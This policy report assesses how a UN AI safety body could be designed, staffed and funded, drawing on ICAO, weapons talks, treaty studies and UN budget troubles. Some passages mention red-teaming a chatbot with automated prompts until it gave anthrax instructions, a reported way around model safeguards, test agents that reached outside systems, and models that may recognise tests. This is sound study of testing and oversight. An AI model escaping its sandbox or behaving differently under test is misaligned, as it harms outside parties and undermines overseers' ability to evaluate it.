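ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, writes safety standards for international flights. Its Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts, reviews a proposed standard, asks governments and industry for comments, and reviews it again. The Council, a group of elected member states, can then adopt the standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all members register disapproval. The process usually takes about two years from the first formal review to the date the standard applies, and specialists may already have spent several years on the draft.

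A safety standard can take years to come into force even when the need for it is obvious. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014. In November 2015 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted a standard requiring airlines to track aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. It applied from November 2018, four years and eight months after the disappearance.

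A country that cannot or will not follow a standard has to notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) of the difference, and ICAO informs the other members. If a country lets airline pilots fly beyond the international age limit, for example, other countries can refuse to let those pilots into their airspace. ICAO can therefore adopt a standard without unanimous support, and each government can decide which exceptions it will tolerate. But governments often fail to report their differences, so a country that has reported none may still not be complying.

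Since 1999 ICAO has also audited its members. Its auditors examine whether a country has adequate aviation laws, a working regulator and enough trained inspectors, and whether the regulator gets problems fixed. They don't certify airlines or aircraft. On average, countries have put in place about 70 per cent of what the auditors look for. If the auditors find an immediate danger and the country does not correct it, ICAO publishes the finding. Other governments impose the penalties. The United States, which began rating foreign regulators in 1992, can stop airlines from poorly supervised countries from adding flights to American airports, and the European Union has banned unsafe airlines since 2006. Trager and colleagues' plan for certifying countries' AI rules depends on the same kind of pressure from other governments.

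The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett calculated that an airline passenger's risk of dying was about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk therefore fell by about 6 per cent a year before the audits and about 8 per cent a year across the period in which they began. The faster fall is only weak evidence that the audits helped, because airlines were also buying more reliable aircraft and better warning systems over the same years.

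ICAO's clearest contribution is probably spreading methods that leading countries already use. In the mid-1970s, American regulators began requiring alarms that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and ICAO later made them an international standard. An AI body could do the same with tests developed in London or Washington. It would have less to work with than ICAO, however. Few countries have an AI institute, whereas almost all have an aviation regulator. Crash investigators can usually recover an aircraft's flight recorders and work out why it crashed, but an AI developer may hold the only records of what its agent did.

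### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

In May 2014, governments met at the UN in Geneva for their first talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Any of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

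Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Russia's procedural objections also forced delegates to cancel several formal meetings that week (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

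On 21 November, the delegates agreed to another two years of work. The experts may now draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The mandate is stronger than earlier ones, but twelve years of meetings have produced no new binding rule, and activists say that armed forces have already used autonomous weapons in a few conflicts.

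This was the result even though 163 states had called for the negotiation of an instrument in a General Assembly committee in October 2026. Those states could still leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty among themselves. Canada started such a process for anti-personnel mines in October 1996, after a weak result under the same convention, and 122 countries signed a ban 14 months later. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined the ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack.

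The founders of an AI safety body do not have to adopt a consensus rule, and governments may agree more easily on civilian testing than on weapons limits. But the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, helped lead the resistance to weapons limits in Geneva.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Four cases can show how institutions succeed or fail, but not how often. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to answer that question by collecting every study that had measured a treaty's effect. They screened 24,096 records, found 224 suitable studies and could combine 82 of them statistically. Their analysis covers 53 treaties and 199 estimates.

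The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour, pollution and trade. To compare them, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error is the usual measure of how uncertain an estimate is. A treaty that reduced a harm by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 4, would have a Z of 2.5. One that reduced a harm by 50 per cent, with a standard error of 25, would have a Z of only 2, although it may well have done far more good. The method is therefore better at finding consistent effects than large ones.

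Only treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their goals. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security did not, and some may have caused harm. One study of the UN's Convention against Torture, for instance, found that states were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found the opposite. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the researchers suggested that authoritarian governments may sign such treaties for a quick political advantage.

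Hoffman and colleagues also tested four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, had a clear link to success. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, which summarises the project, concludes that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. By that standard, an AI body that only collected and published reports would probably not be worth the effort.

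The data support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement depends on two treaties. Governments may also accept penalties mainly where they already want to cooperate, and that willingness could explain some of the treaties' success. The sample includes 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties because researchers can only measure those with enough data.

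Hoffman and colleagues also speculated that treaties negotiated in bodies with more than 100 members, such as the UN, may work less well than those with fewer parties. The Montreal Protocol fits this pattern only in part, since fewer than 50 countries signed it at first and nearly all the others joined later.

### How many organisations stay active?

A safety body could also continue to exist but achieve very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much with one another as their size, distance and shared language would predict. She called it a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the standard directory of international organisations no longer listed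 it or listed it as inactive.

About 52 per cent of the organisations were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real freedom to act and if their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US government gives diplomats posted there. Two African trade organisations with many of the same members have their headquarters in Gaborone and Lusaka. Diplomats received no hardship pay in Gaborone but up to 20 per cent extra in Lusaka. Gray had also expected rival organisations in the same region to weaken one another, but found no clear link.

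Gray's results cover only economic organisations, and a correlation with the location of the headquarters does not prove that moving a body would revive it. Trade is also an imperfect measure of success, because a body can fail at its original task and succeed at another. The West African bloc ECOWAS, for example, achieved little on trade but became an effective peacekeeper. In a later policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record.

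Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found a much higher death rate. More than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer exist. Her sample includes all kinds of organisations and spans two world wars. Both studies suggest that the launch of an AI body would be poor evidence of how it will perform later. Gray's results also give some support for letting staff publish without asking members first and for putting the office where good engineers want to live.

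### Institutional speed and model releases

The AI Panel is faster than most of these bodies, but frontier developers are faster still. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, or about one flagship model every three months. The last column shows how many models a company would release at that rate during each process.

| Process | Dates | Duration | New models from one company |
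|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC's sixth cycle | October 2015 to March 2023 | 7 years 5 months | 30 |
| IPCC's special report on 1.5°C | December 2015 to October 2018 | 2 years 10 months | 11 |
| Montreal Protocol, from the report of the ozone hole to signature | May 1985 to September 1987 | 2 years 4 months | 9 |
| ICAO's tracking standard, from the disappearance of flight 370 to application | March 2014 to November 2018 | 4 years 8 months | 19 |
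| Autonomous weapons, from the first meeting to the current deadline | May 2014 to 2028 | About 14 years | About 56 |
| AI Panel's first report | March to July 2026 | 4 months | 1 |
| AI Panel's yearly cycle | Every year | 12 months | 4 |

These counts overstate the problem for some kinds of work. The AI Panel's finding that developers largely design their own safety tests still holds when a new model appears. A standard for reporting incidents could also last for years. But a statement about what models can do, or a list of tests they still fail, may be out of date before governments discuss it.

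ICAO and the Montreal Protocol's members partly solved this problem by putting the basic duties, which hardly ever change, in their founding treaties and the technical details in annexes and lists that members can revise by a much simpler procedure. An AI treaty could set out the duty to test and leave the choice of tests to a technical council that meets every month. Governments would have to trust that council with decisions they could not easily reverse, and in the talks on the AI Panel they could not even agree on full rules of procedure.

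More frequent reports would only partly reduce the delay, because the evidence is already old when the AI Panel receives it. Suppose that researchers need six months to study a new model and publish the results, that the Panel stops adding evidence two months before its report appears, and that governments rely on the report for the next twelve months. By the end of that year, governments are using evidence about models that came out 20 months earlier. Publishing a brief every three months would cut that to eleven months. The Panel or another body would have to test new models itself to shorten the six months that research takes.

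## What staff, computing power and access would it need, and what would that cost?

A body that tests frontier models needs skilled people, computing power and the developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute has some of each. In May 2026 four of its experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it listed the materials and gave step-by-step instructions, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it tells developers what it finds so that they can try to fix it.

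A body that only reviews published research doesn't need most of this. An inspectorate for data centres needs fewer people who can get past a chatbot's safeguards and more who understand chips, power systems and accounting.

### The people

An AI safety body could run standard tests and publish the scores fairly easily, but it would need skilled staff to work out what the scores mean. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) needs. It explains that testers have to experiment with scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, because a model may do much better with one setup than with another. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's working to find out whether it really solved a problem, or failed only because the question was faulty.

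IFP is optimistic in assuming that a good set of tests can run for many years before it needs major changes, and that the engineers who write tests can later move on to other work. The UN's Panel found that models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, and a body whose tests became too easy that quickly would have to keep its test writers.

It also needs people from developing countries, partly to test models in languages that few engineers in London or San Francisco speak. Most of these countries have few experts to send. In the resolution that created the Panel, the UN General Assembly asked donors to help with travel costs for participants from developing countries, but help with travel doesn't cover training. Fifty one-year training places at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year. Some graduates would then join AI companies, so their governments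 might want them to promise to return home first.

### Pay

The UN could probably match the British institute's pay, but not the companies'. The UN Secretariat estimated that one mid-career (P-4) economist in Geneva would cost the UN $219,800 a year, including benefits, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). If two thirds of that were pay, the economist would earn about $147,000, usually free of national income tax.

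At the British institute, staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), which leaves roughly $118,000 after income tax and national insurance. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, and some told a reporter they saw the job as a government "tour of duty". A UN body could appeal to the same motive, but it would compete with the British institute for the same few people.

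The UN also has little freedom to pay more for rare skills. IFP recommends that the American center pay its senior researchers more than the federal scale normally allows. An office in the UN Secretariat would have to use the UN's common pay scale, which the IAEA and ICAO also use. A body with its own treaty could set its own pay, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund do.

Hiring is also slow. When the Secretariat costed ten new posts for the UN's technology office in 2024, it assumed they would be vacant half the time in the first year. That office's predecessor had eleven positions that November. Two were vacant, and junior professional officers, whose own governments normally pay for them, filled three.

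### Borrowed experts

Secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee and usually keeps paying the salary, is a cheaper way to get scarce skills, such as knowledge of the latest models. But seconded employees expect to return to the lender. An engineer on loan from OpenAI might judge an OpenAI model too leniently, or learn the weaknesses of Google's. An official on loan from a ministry might take secret test results back to it. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments or other outsiders, but seconded staff may still want to please the employer they will return to.

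In 1997 the General Assembly restricted the use of staff whom governments lend to the Secretariat free of charge, because rich countries could afford to lend far more people than poor ones. It made an exception for very specialised skills needed for a limited time, and testing AI models would probably qualify.

Shares are another source of conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The Star reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, ignoring the effect of new shares, a $10,000 stake from the start of 2023 would be worth $2.25 million. A UN body should ask every recruit to sell such shares, even though it would lose some good candidates, because a tester who kept them would gain a great deal from a clean result.

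A UN AI safety body would find it hard to avoid hiring former employees of AI companies. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people who once led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A sensible rule would keep staff seconded from a company away from its models and those of its competitors. Because there are so few frontier developers, this rule would keep an engineer from OpenAI away from nearly every model worth testing. Company secondees are therefore better suited to building tests than to judging results.

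### Computing power

Testers need computing power mostly to run models, not to train them. A cheap test might give a model one short attempt at a task, while an expensive one might let it work for hours and retry many times. The British institute has warned that developers and policymakers who rely on cheap tests may underestimate a model's hacking skills, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

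A body that tests 30 models a year on 200 tasks, with 50 attempts at each, would run 300,000 attempts. The year's testing would cost $3 million at $10 an attempt, or $60 million at $200. A body with the smaller budget might stop a test too soon and wrongly call a model harmless.

The UN has little computing power to start with. Accascina would build his evaluation unit on the UN's International Computing Centre, but the centre serves only clients inside the UN system, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions. It would need a new mandate and almost certainly new equipment. The Secretariat's 2025 budget request for its technology office included $24,800 to buy computers.

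Companies might provide the computing power for free. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That lab will look for biological threats, so it doesn't have to judge its donors. A testing body would have to judge them, and a company could withdraw its credits after an unwelcome report. Governments could avoid this by legally requiring developers to pay for a fixed amount of testing, whatever the results.

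### Access to models and records

An ordinary account tells a tester nothing about unreleased models, or about the skills that a released model's safeguards hide.

Access before release gives the developer time to fix problems, and it is the only way for outsiders to test models that are not made public. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to make its Mythos model public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

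Testing a version of the model without safeguards saves time and gives a clearer answer. The British team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. If the team had failed, it would not have known whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguards were blocking it. Testers who can switch off the safeguards can measure the model's skill first and then test the safeguards.

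The hardest things to get are internal records, including training data, logs of what a company's own agents have done, and readings of a model's internal activity. Even the British institute receives no information on how the leading models are trained. Without such records, testers have to judge a model from its answers and cannot check whether it learned to recognise a test. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the summer's incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic agents all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. To understand these incidents, outsiders would need the companies' logs as well as the finished models.

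Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that frontier laboratories have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as their own staff. The laboratories can withdraw this access unless a contract or a law prevents them.

### Secure premises and legal protection

A developer would normally keep an unreleased model on its own servers and let testers connect to it, rather than send it to an ordinary office in Geneva. The testers would still need secure computers, locked rooms and background checks to keep their reports secret.

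The laboratories also have to stop the models they test from reaching outside systems. Anthropic's agents reached other organisations' systems during tests after a configuration error gave them internet access. A UN body with a badly isolated laboratory could cause a similar incident, and its member states would be the likely victims.

A safety body within the UN would be covered by the UN's existing legal immunity. Under a 1946 convention, courts and police cannot search UN premises or seize UN files, and staff are immune from legal process for what they do in their jobs. A prosecutor therefore could not charge a UN tester for getting a model to write malicious code, and a court could not order the UN to hand over a developer's secrets. A new treaty body would have to negotiate similar terms, and an institution outside the UN would get only the immunity its host country grants.

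The same immunity might worry developers, because a company could not sue the UN in an ordinary court if a UN employee leaked its unreleased model. American courts cited this immunity when they dismissed Haitians' claims over the cholera that UN peacekeepers brought to Haiti. Before agreeing to a test, a careful company would ask for binding arbitration, insurance, and written rules on who may read a report and when the findings become public.

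### What comparable bodies spend

Britain spends far more on testing AI than the United States does. The British science department gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current work (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 HM Treasury announced another £120 million but did not say what period it would cover. If spread evenly over the last three years of the plan, it would bring the budget to £100 million a year in those years.

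The 2027 budget request would raise the American center's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Congress was still considering the request in June. IFP counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes part of a loan from a government technology fund.

The table compares these institutes with other bodies. Amounts marked "about" or "roughly" are rounded to show each body's scale in the mid-2020s, not its exact appropriation.

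| Body | What it does | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models, does research | £66m in 2025/26; £60m in 2026/27, before the extra £120m (DSIT) | About 100 (The Star); the institute counts more than 100 technical staff alone |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models, writes standards | $11.0m in 2026; $28.0m requested for 2027 (Gates and Szakal) | Not given in the budget request |
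| EU AI Office | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI | About €46m at its launch in 2024 | More than 125 in 2025 |
| IPCC secretariat | Supports the climate reports | Roughly CHF 8m to 10m in 2025, including meetings and authors' travel | About 15 |
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | Organises meetings, helps members report | Roughly $2m in 2025, including the convention's meetings | 4 |
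| OPCW | Inspects for chemical weapons | About €80m in 2025 | About 500 |
| IAEA, all work | Nuclear safety, development and inspection | More than €400m in 2025 | About 2,500 |
| IAEA, safeguards only | Inspects nuclear material | About €160m in 2025, plus voluntary money | More than 800, with contractors |
| ICAO | Writes aviation standards, audits states | About C$120m in 2025 | Several hundred |

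Testing AI costs much more per member of staff than inspecting chemical plants. The OPCW spends about €160,000 per member of staff. The British institute's £60 million divided among 100 people is £600,000 each, about four times as much. The comparison is crude because the British figure also covers computing and outside research, and the institute may employ well over 100 people. Even so, a budget based on the OPCW's costs would be much too small for an AI testing body.

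### An estimate for three sizes

The following estimate is original arithmetic, not a published costing. It uses one formula for all three bodies:

Yearly cost = (N × C + K + S + T) × (1 + h)

N is the number of staff, and C is the full yearly cost of employing one person. K is the cost of computing, S of security and equipment, and T of travel. h is the share added for overhead, such as offices and administration. Amounts in the table are in millions of US dollars, except for the cost per person, and exclude one-off costs such as a new building.

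| | Staff × full cost | Computing | Security and equipment | Travel | Overhead | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific secretariat, low | 20 × $200,000 = 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10% | **5** |
| Scientific secretariat, high | 50 × $220,000 = 11.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15% | **15** |
| Testing institute, low | 100 × $350,000 = 35.0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10% | **46** |
| Testing institute, high | 250 × $450,000 = 112.5 | 60 | 15 | 5 | 15% | **221** |
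| Inspectorate, low | 300 × $200,000 = 60.0 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 10% | **90** |
| Inspectorate, high | 900 × $250,000 = 225.0 | 20 | 60 | 15 | 15% | **368** |

The secretariat's cost per person is based on the 16 posts proposed for 2026 in the UN's technology office, which would have averaged $196,000 each. The low case assumes about as many people as now help the Panel. It also covers travel for 40 experts to meet in person twice a year at $3,300 a trip, close to what the UN trade body UNCTAD budgeted for delegates from developing countries to attend a working group.

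The estimate for the testing institute uses IFP's figure of about $350,000 per technical employee, a salary of $195,200 multiplied by roughly 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. The low case adds 10 per cent for overhead, as IFP does. The high case assumes better pay, the more expensive tests described above, and enough posts to include 50 people from developing countries. The security amounts are guesses in both cases.

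The size of an inspectorate depends on how its inspectors work. In the low case, teams of three visit each of 100 data centres once a month for three days. That takes 10,800 days in the field a year, about three quarters of the IAEA's total for 2025. If each inspector can spend 60 days a year in the field, the body needs 180 inspectors, plus 120 analysts, engineers and other staff.

In the high case, two inspectors are on duty day and night at each of 50 sites. Staffing two posts around the clock takes 17,520 hours a year, and one person works about 1,600, so each site needs 11 inspectors. That makes 550 inspectors, plus 350 support staff. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also provides for continuous access and would cover every site with more than 16 top-end chips, so its inspectorate could cost much more than $368 million unless sensors replaced most of the people.

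The cost of the secretariat and the inspectorate depends most on staff numbers. Increasing inspectors and support staff from 300 to 900 adds $132 million to the low case if nothing else changes. For the testing institute, the assumed price of each attempt at a task matters most. Raising it from $10 to $200 adds about $63 million, slightly more than the $58 million that 150 extra employees would add.

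The low figure for testing is probably too low for an institute of 100 people, because Britain's plan for one about that size would cost roughly $80 million a year. IFP estimates that a limited version of the American center would cost $26 million, which is below the range in the table. It puts a version that can do all the work the Trump administration has given the center at $84 million or more, which is within the range. By IFP's multipliers, $84 million would pay for about 185 people. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to write the center into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP and Obernolte were both pricing a national institute, which doesn't need interpreters or an office for dealing with 193 governments.

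The UN's cost estimates for small international mandates are far below the cost of the testing institutes in the table. In 2024, the General Assembly's Fifth Committee, which deals with the budget, considered a resolution on military AI that would require an extra $143,800 in 2025. The UN's technology office asked for $3.4 million for 2026, and the Advisory Committee recommended against all of the ten new posts it proposed because the committee wanted the office to start small and make a better case. The cheapest testing institute would cost about 13 times as much as that office.

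### Is money the main obstacle?

IFP and Obernolte make a good case that money is the main problem for the American center. It already has agreements with developers, so it could put more staff and computing power to work immediately. The UN has no such agreements, so an extra $50 million would not get it access to unreleased models.

The British and American institutes show that access depends more on political power than on spending. Britain's budget is several times as large as America's, yet the US government had Anthropic stop showing Britain its newest model in September 2026 and allowed it to resume in October.

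American officials can also exclude people by nationality. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reported a way around the safeguards. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A UN body with a verified staff list might have avoided the full shutdown, but most of its testers would still have lost access because they would have been foreign nationals. In November 2024, one of the nine people working in the UN technology envoy's office was American.

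Money helps a testing body get access to models. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore all have institutes like Britain's, but only Britain's was allowed to test Mythos. Its ties to American intelligence may explain part of this, and so may its staff, who can find flaws that the developer missed. A company benefits from giving such people access, but gains very little from testers who need months to learn how to use its model. So a UN body that couldn't afford skilled staff would have trouble getting access even if the politics improved.

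The first obstacle therefore depends on the task. A scientific secretariat works from published evidence, so it needs little besides money. A testing institute could usefully spend its first $46 million on testing released models, including the Chinese ones that anyone can download, and on tests in neglected languages. To test models before release, it would need access to them before more money would help. An inspectorate would need a treaty first. Governments that had agreed to inspections of their data centres would probably raise a few hundred million dollars between them, since individual AI companies spend far more than that on chips.

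Accascina acknowledges that neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in letting a multilateral body into its laboratories. He argues that developers still have reason to cooperate, because they want the world to trust them and one multilateral test would spare them a separate deal with each country. That is a real incentive, but it would be stronger if governments promised to accept the UN's test in place of their own, which none of them has done.

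### A small hub that relies on national institutes

The UN could also leave the testing to the institutes that already have access. A hub of 40 people would write common methods, ask national institutes to apply them, compare the results and send a summary to every member state. The hub would cost about $15 million a year, assuming a full cost of $250,000 a person, $4 million for computing, security and travel, and 10 per cent overhead. National governments would keep paying for the tests.

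The hub would avoid the worst of the access problem, because developers would not have to show their models to anyone new. It could start soon and might teach institutes in other countries how to run the same tests. But it would have only the information that national governments chose to share.

Relying on national institutes' findings is a serious weakness for a hub, because the institutes may not publish them. On 26 June 2026, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). He wanted it to resume, according to a press release from his office. A hub that had relied on those findings would have had nothing new to pass on. The British institute also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

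National institutes choose their subjects to suit their own governments. According to Gates and Szakal, the larger American budget is meant to promote the worldwide adoption of American AI and "America’s technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It would also pay for analysis of Chinese models and their weaknesses. The tests may be sound, but China would have reason to doubt a UN summary based on them, and other countries could wonder which weaknesses in American models the center had chosen not to look for.

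Three measures would give the hub some independence. It could ask institutes in two rival countries to test the same downloadable model, and publish both results when they differ. It could list every request that an institute turned down or left unanswered, so that readers would know which models nobody had checked for them. It could also employ its own 15 testers to repeat a sample of the work, which would add nearly $6 million a year. They could repeat any test of a released model, but they would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one, and the hub was supposed to make asking for such access unnecessary.

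## Could the UN pay for it?

Even a small hub for national AI institutes would cost about $15 million a year, and the UN is short of cash for work its members have already approved. In January 2026, Guterres warned members of "imminent financial collapse", Newsday reported. Governments have been cutting the regular budget, and even after the cuts, some don't pay their share.

The General Assembly approved a budget of $3,450,426,300 for 2026, $270 million (about 7 per cent) less than in 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Guterres had proposed a 15 per cent cut, the figure some accounts mention. The UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January, though the American mission to the UN counts nearly 2,600. Guterres gave a total of 3,116 in October, which may include later cuts.

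*‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General has proposed a budget of about $3.3 billion for 2027, $40.8 million less than in 2026. *Jimoh Ibrahim-led UN Committee Considers $3.3bn Budget* (Babs-Kufeji, 2026) gives two totals. The core budget is $3.302 billion and would pay for 11,150 posts. Building work in Nairobi and Geneva brings the total to $3.408 billion, which is probably the right figure to compare with the $3.45 billion for 2026, because the difference roughly matches the reported cut. The Fifth Committee, which handles the General Assembly's budget, had not announced a decision by 1 December 2026. A year earlier it finished just before the New Year.

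### An approved budget is not cash

At the end of 2025, members owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts*. Jose Navarro, a financial controller, writes in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) that to get through that autumn, the Secretariat borrowed $250 million from a reserve to pay September salaries, then $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed war crimes tribunals.

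By July 2026 the UN had collected only 56 per cent of the year's dues, according to PassBlue's *‘We’ve Prevented a Crash,’ Says UN Controller About the Organization’s Cash Woes* (2026). The controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected the cash to run out after August. He promised that the September meeting of world leaders would go ahead "by scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). A large American payment arrived that month, but the Congressional Research Service traces the shortfalls back nearly a decade, before the present US administration took office.

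Delays in funding would harm an AI testing institute more than most UN offices. Even if the Assembly approved $46 million for it, the controller might have to hold back a third until December. A department can postpone a conference until then, but an institute that cannot pay for computing power in September cannot test that month's new models when they are released. It could also lose its engineers, who can easily find other jobs.

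### How the UN returned money it had never received

Until June 2026, one of the UN's own rules made each shortage worse. If the UN spent less than its approved budget, it had to credit the difference against members' next bills. The rule made sense while everyone paid. But Catherine Pollard, the UN's management chief, explained to its budget committee that the UN also had to give credits when it had underspent only because dues had not arrived, and that even members that had paid nothing received them.

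Suppose the yearly budget is $1,000 million. One member owes 22 per cent of it and never pays, while the others owe $780 million and pay on time. In the first year the UN receives and spends $780 million. The old rule treats the missing $220 million as unspent and credits it to all members according to their shares. The paying members get 78 per cent of it, or about $172 million, so the next year they send only $608 million. The UN then underspends by $392 million, so the next credit is larger.

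| In millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved budget | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Credits to the members that pay, old rule | 0 | 172 | 305 |
| Cash received, old rule | 780 | 608 | 475 |
| Cash received, new rule | 780 | 780 | 780 |

In the example, one member's refusal to pay its 22 per cent share costs the UN more than half of its budget within three years. The actual decline was slower because the credits came a year later and the debtor sometimes paid part of its bill. The UN reported that at the start of 2024 it had $67 million in its cash reserves and had to return $114 million.

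Governments took a long time to agree on a remedy, postponing a decision in March 2026. In May, Norway's delegate called the old rule a "death spiral", and China's delegate rejected a method based on the dues actually collected, calling it "neither fair nor reasonable" because he thought it would not encourage anyone to pay (United Nations' *Resuming Session ‘Under Considerable Strain’ of Ongoing UN Liquidity Crisis*). On 30 June, the Assembly adopted a compromise without a vote.

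Under the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), the UN now returns unspent money only if it has received it. It still returns unexpected income and money set aside for earlier commitments that it has since cancelled. If part of the unspent money is missing because a member did not pay, the UN records that part in a separate account as the amount it would owe if the dues arrived. In the example, the paying members would get no credits and would owe the full $780 million every year.

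The new rule also limits what the UN could do with a sudden repayment. If the debtor in the example paid two years' dues at once, the UN would receive $1,220 million against a budget of $1,000 million and would have to return the extra $220 million. So if the United States settled all its debts, the UN would have more cash, but the Assembly would probably not have a large surplus to spend on AI.

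Sources disagree on how much the change saves and when it starts. In October 2025 Guterres expected the regular budget to lose $600 million in credits in 2027, according to ThePrint. Ramanathan later put the figure at $420 million, plus $900 million for peacekeeping, which matches the total of about $1.3 billion in most UN statements. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) gives a starting date of July 2027, but the resolution applies to peacekeeping bills from July 2026.

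The change is a four-year trial, and the Assembly will decide at the session that opens in September 2028 whether to continue it. The old rule could so return just as a new AI body was hiring its staff. Eugene Chen, an independent UN analyst, told PassBlue that the main problem remains because Washington has adopted "a la carte financing" and the UN has found no way to work around it.

### Who owes the money

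At the end of April 2026, the United States owed about $2 billion to the UN's regular budget, China $429 million, Japan $152 million and Venezuela $40 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Funding the United Nations*. China had paid its 2026 dues in full by September. In October, an Indian diplomat complained that a single member owed over 90 per cent of the arrears (The New Indian Express, *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*, 2026).

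That member is the United States. In August the State Department told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million of about $5 billion in debts, as AP's *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026) reported. It paid $827 million the next month. The published figures for arrears vary widely, mostly because they cover different dates and budgets:

| Amount unpaid | When | What it covers | Source |
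|---|---|---|---|
| $1.57 billion | End of 2025 | All members, regular budget | United Nations |
| $2.8 billion | 30 April 2026 | The same, including unpaid bills for 2026 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| $1.46 billion | October 2026 | The same, after large payments from China and the United States | The New Indian Express |
| About $5 billion | August 2026 | United States only, regular budget and peacekeeping | AP |
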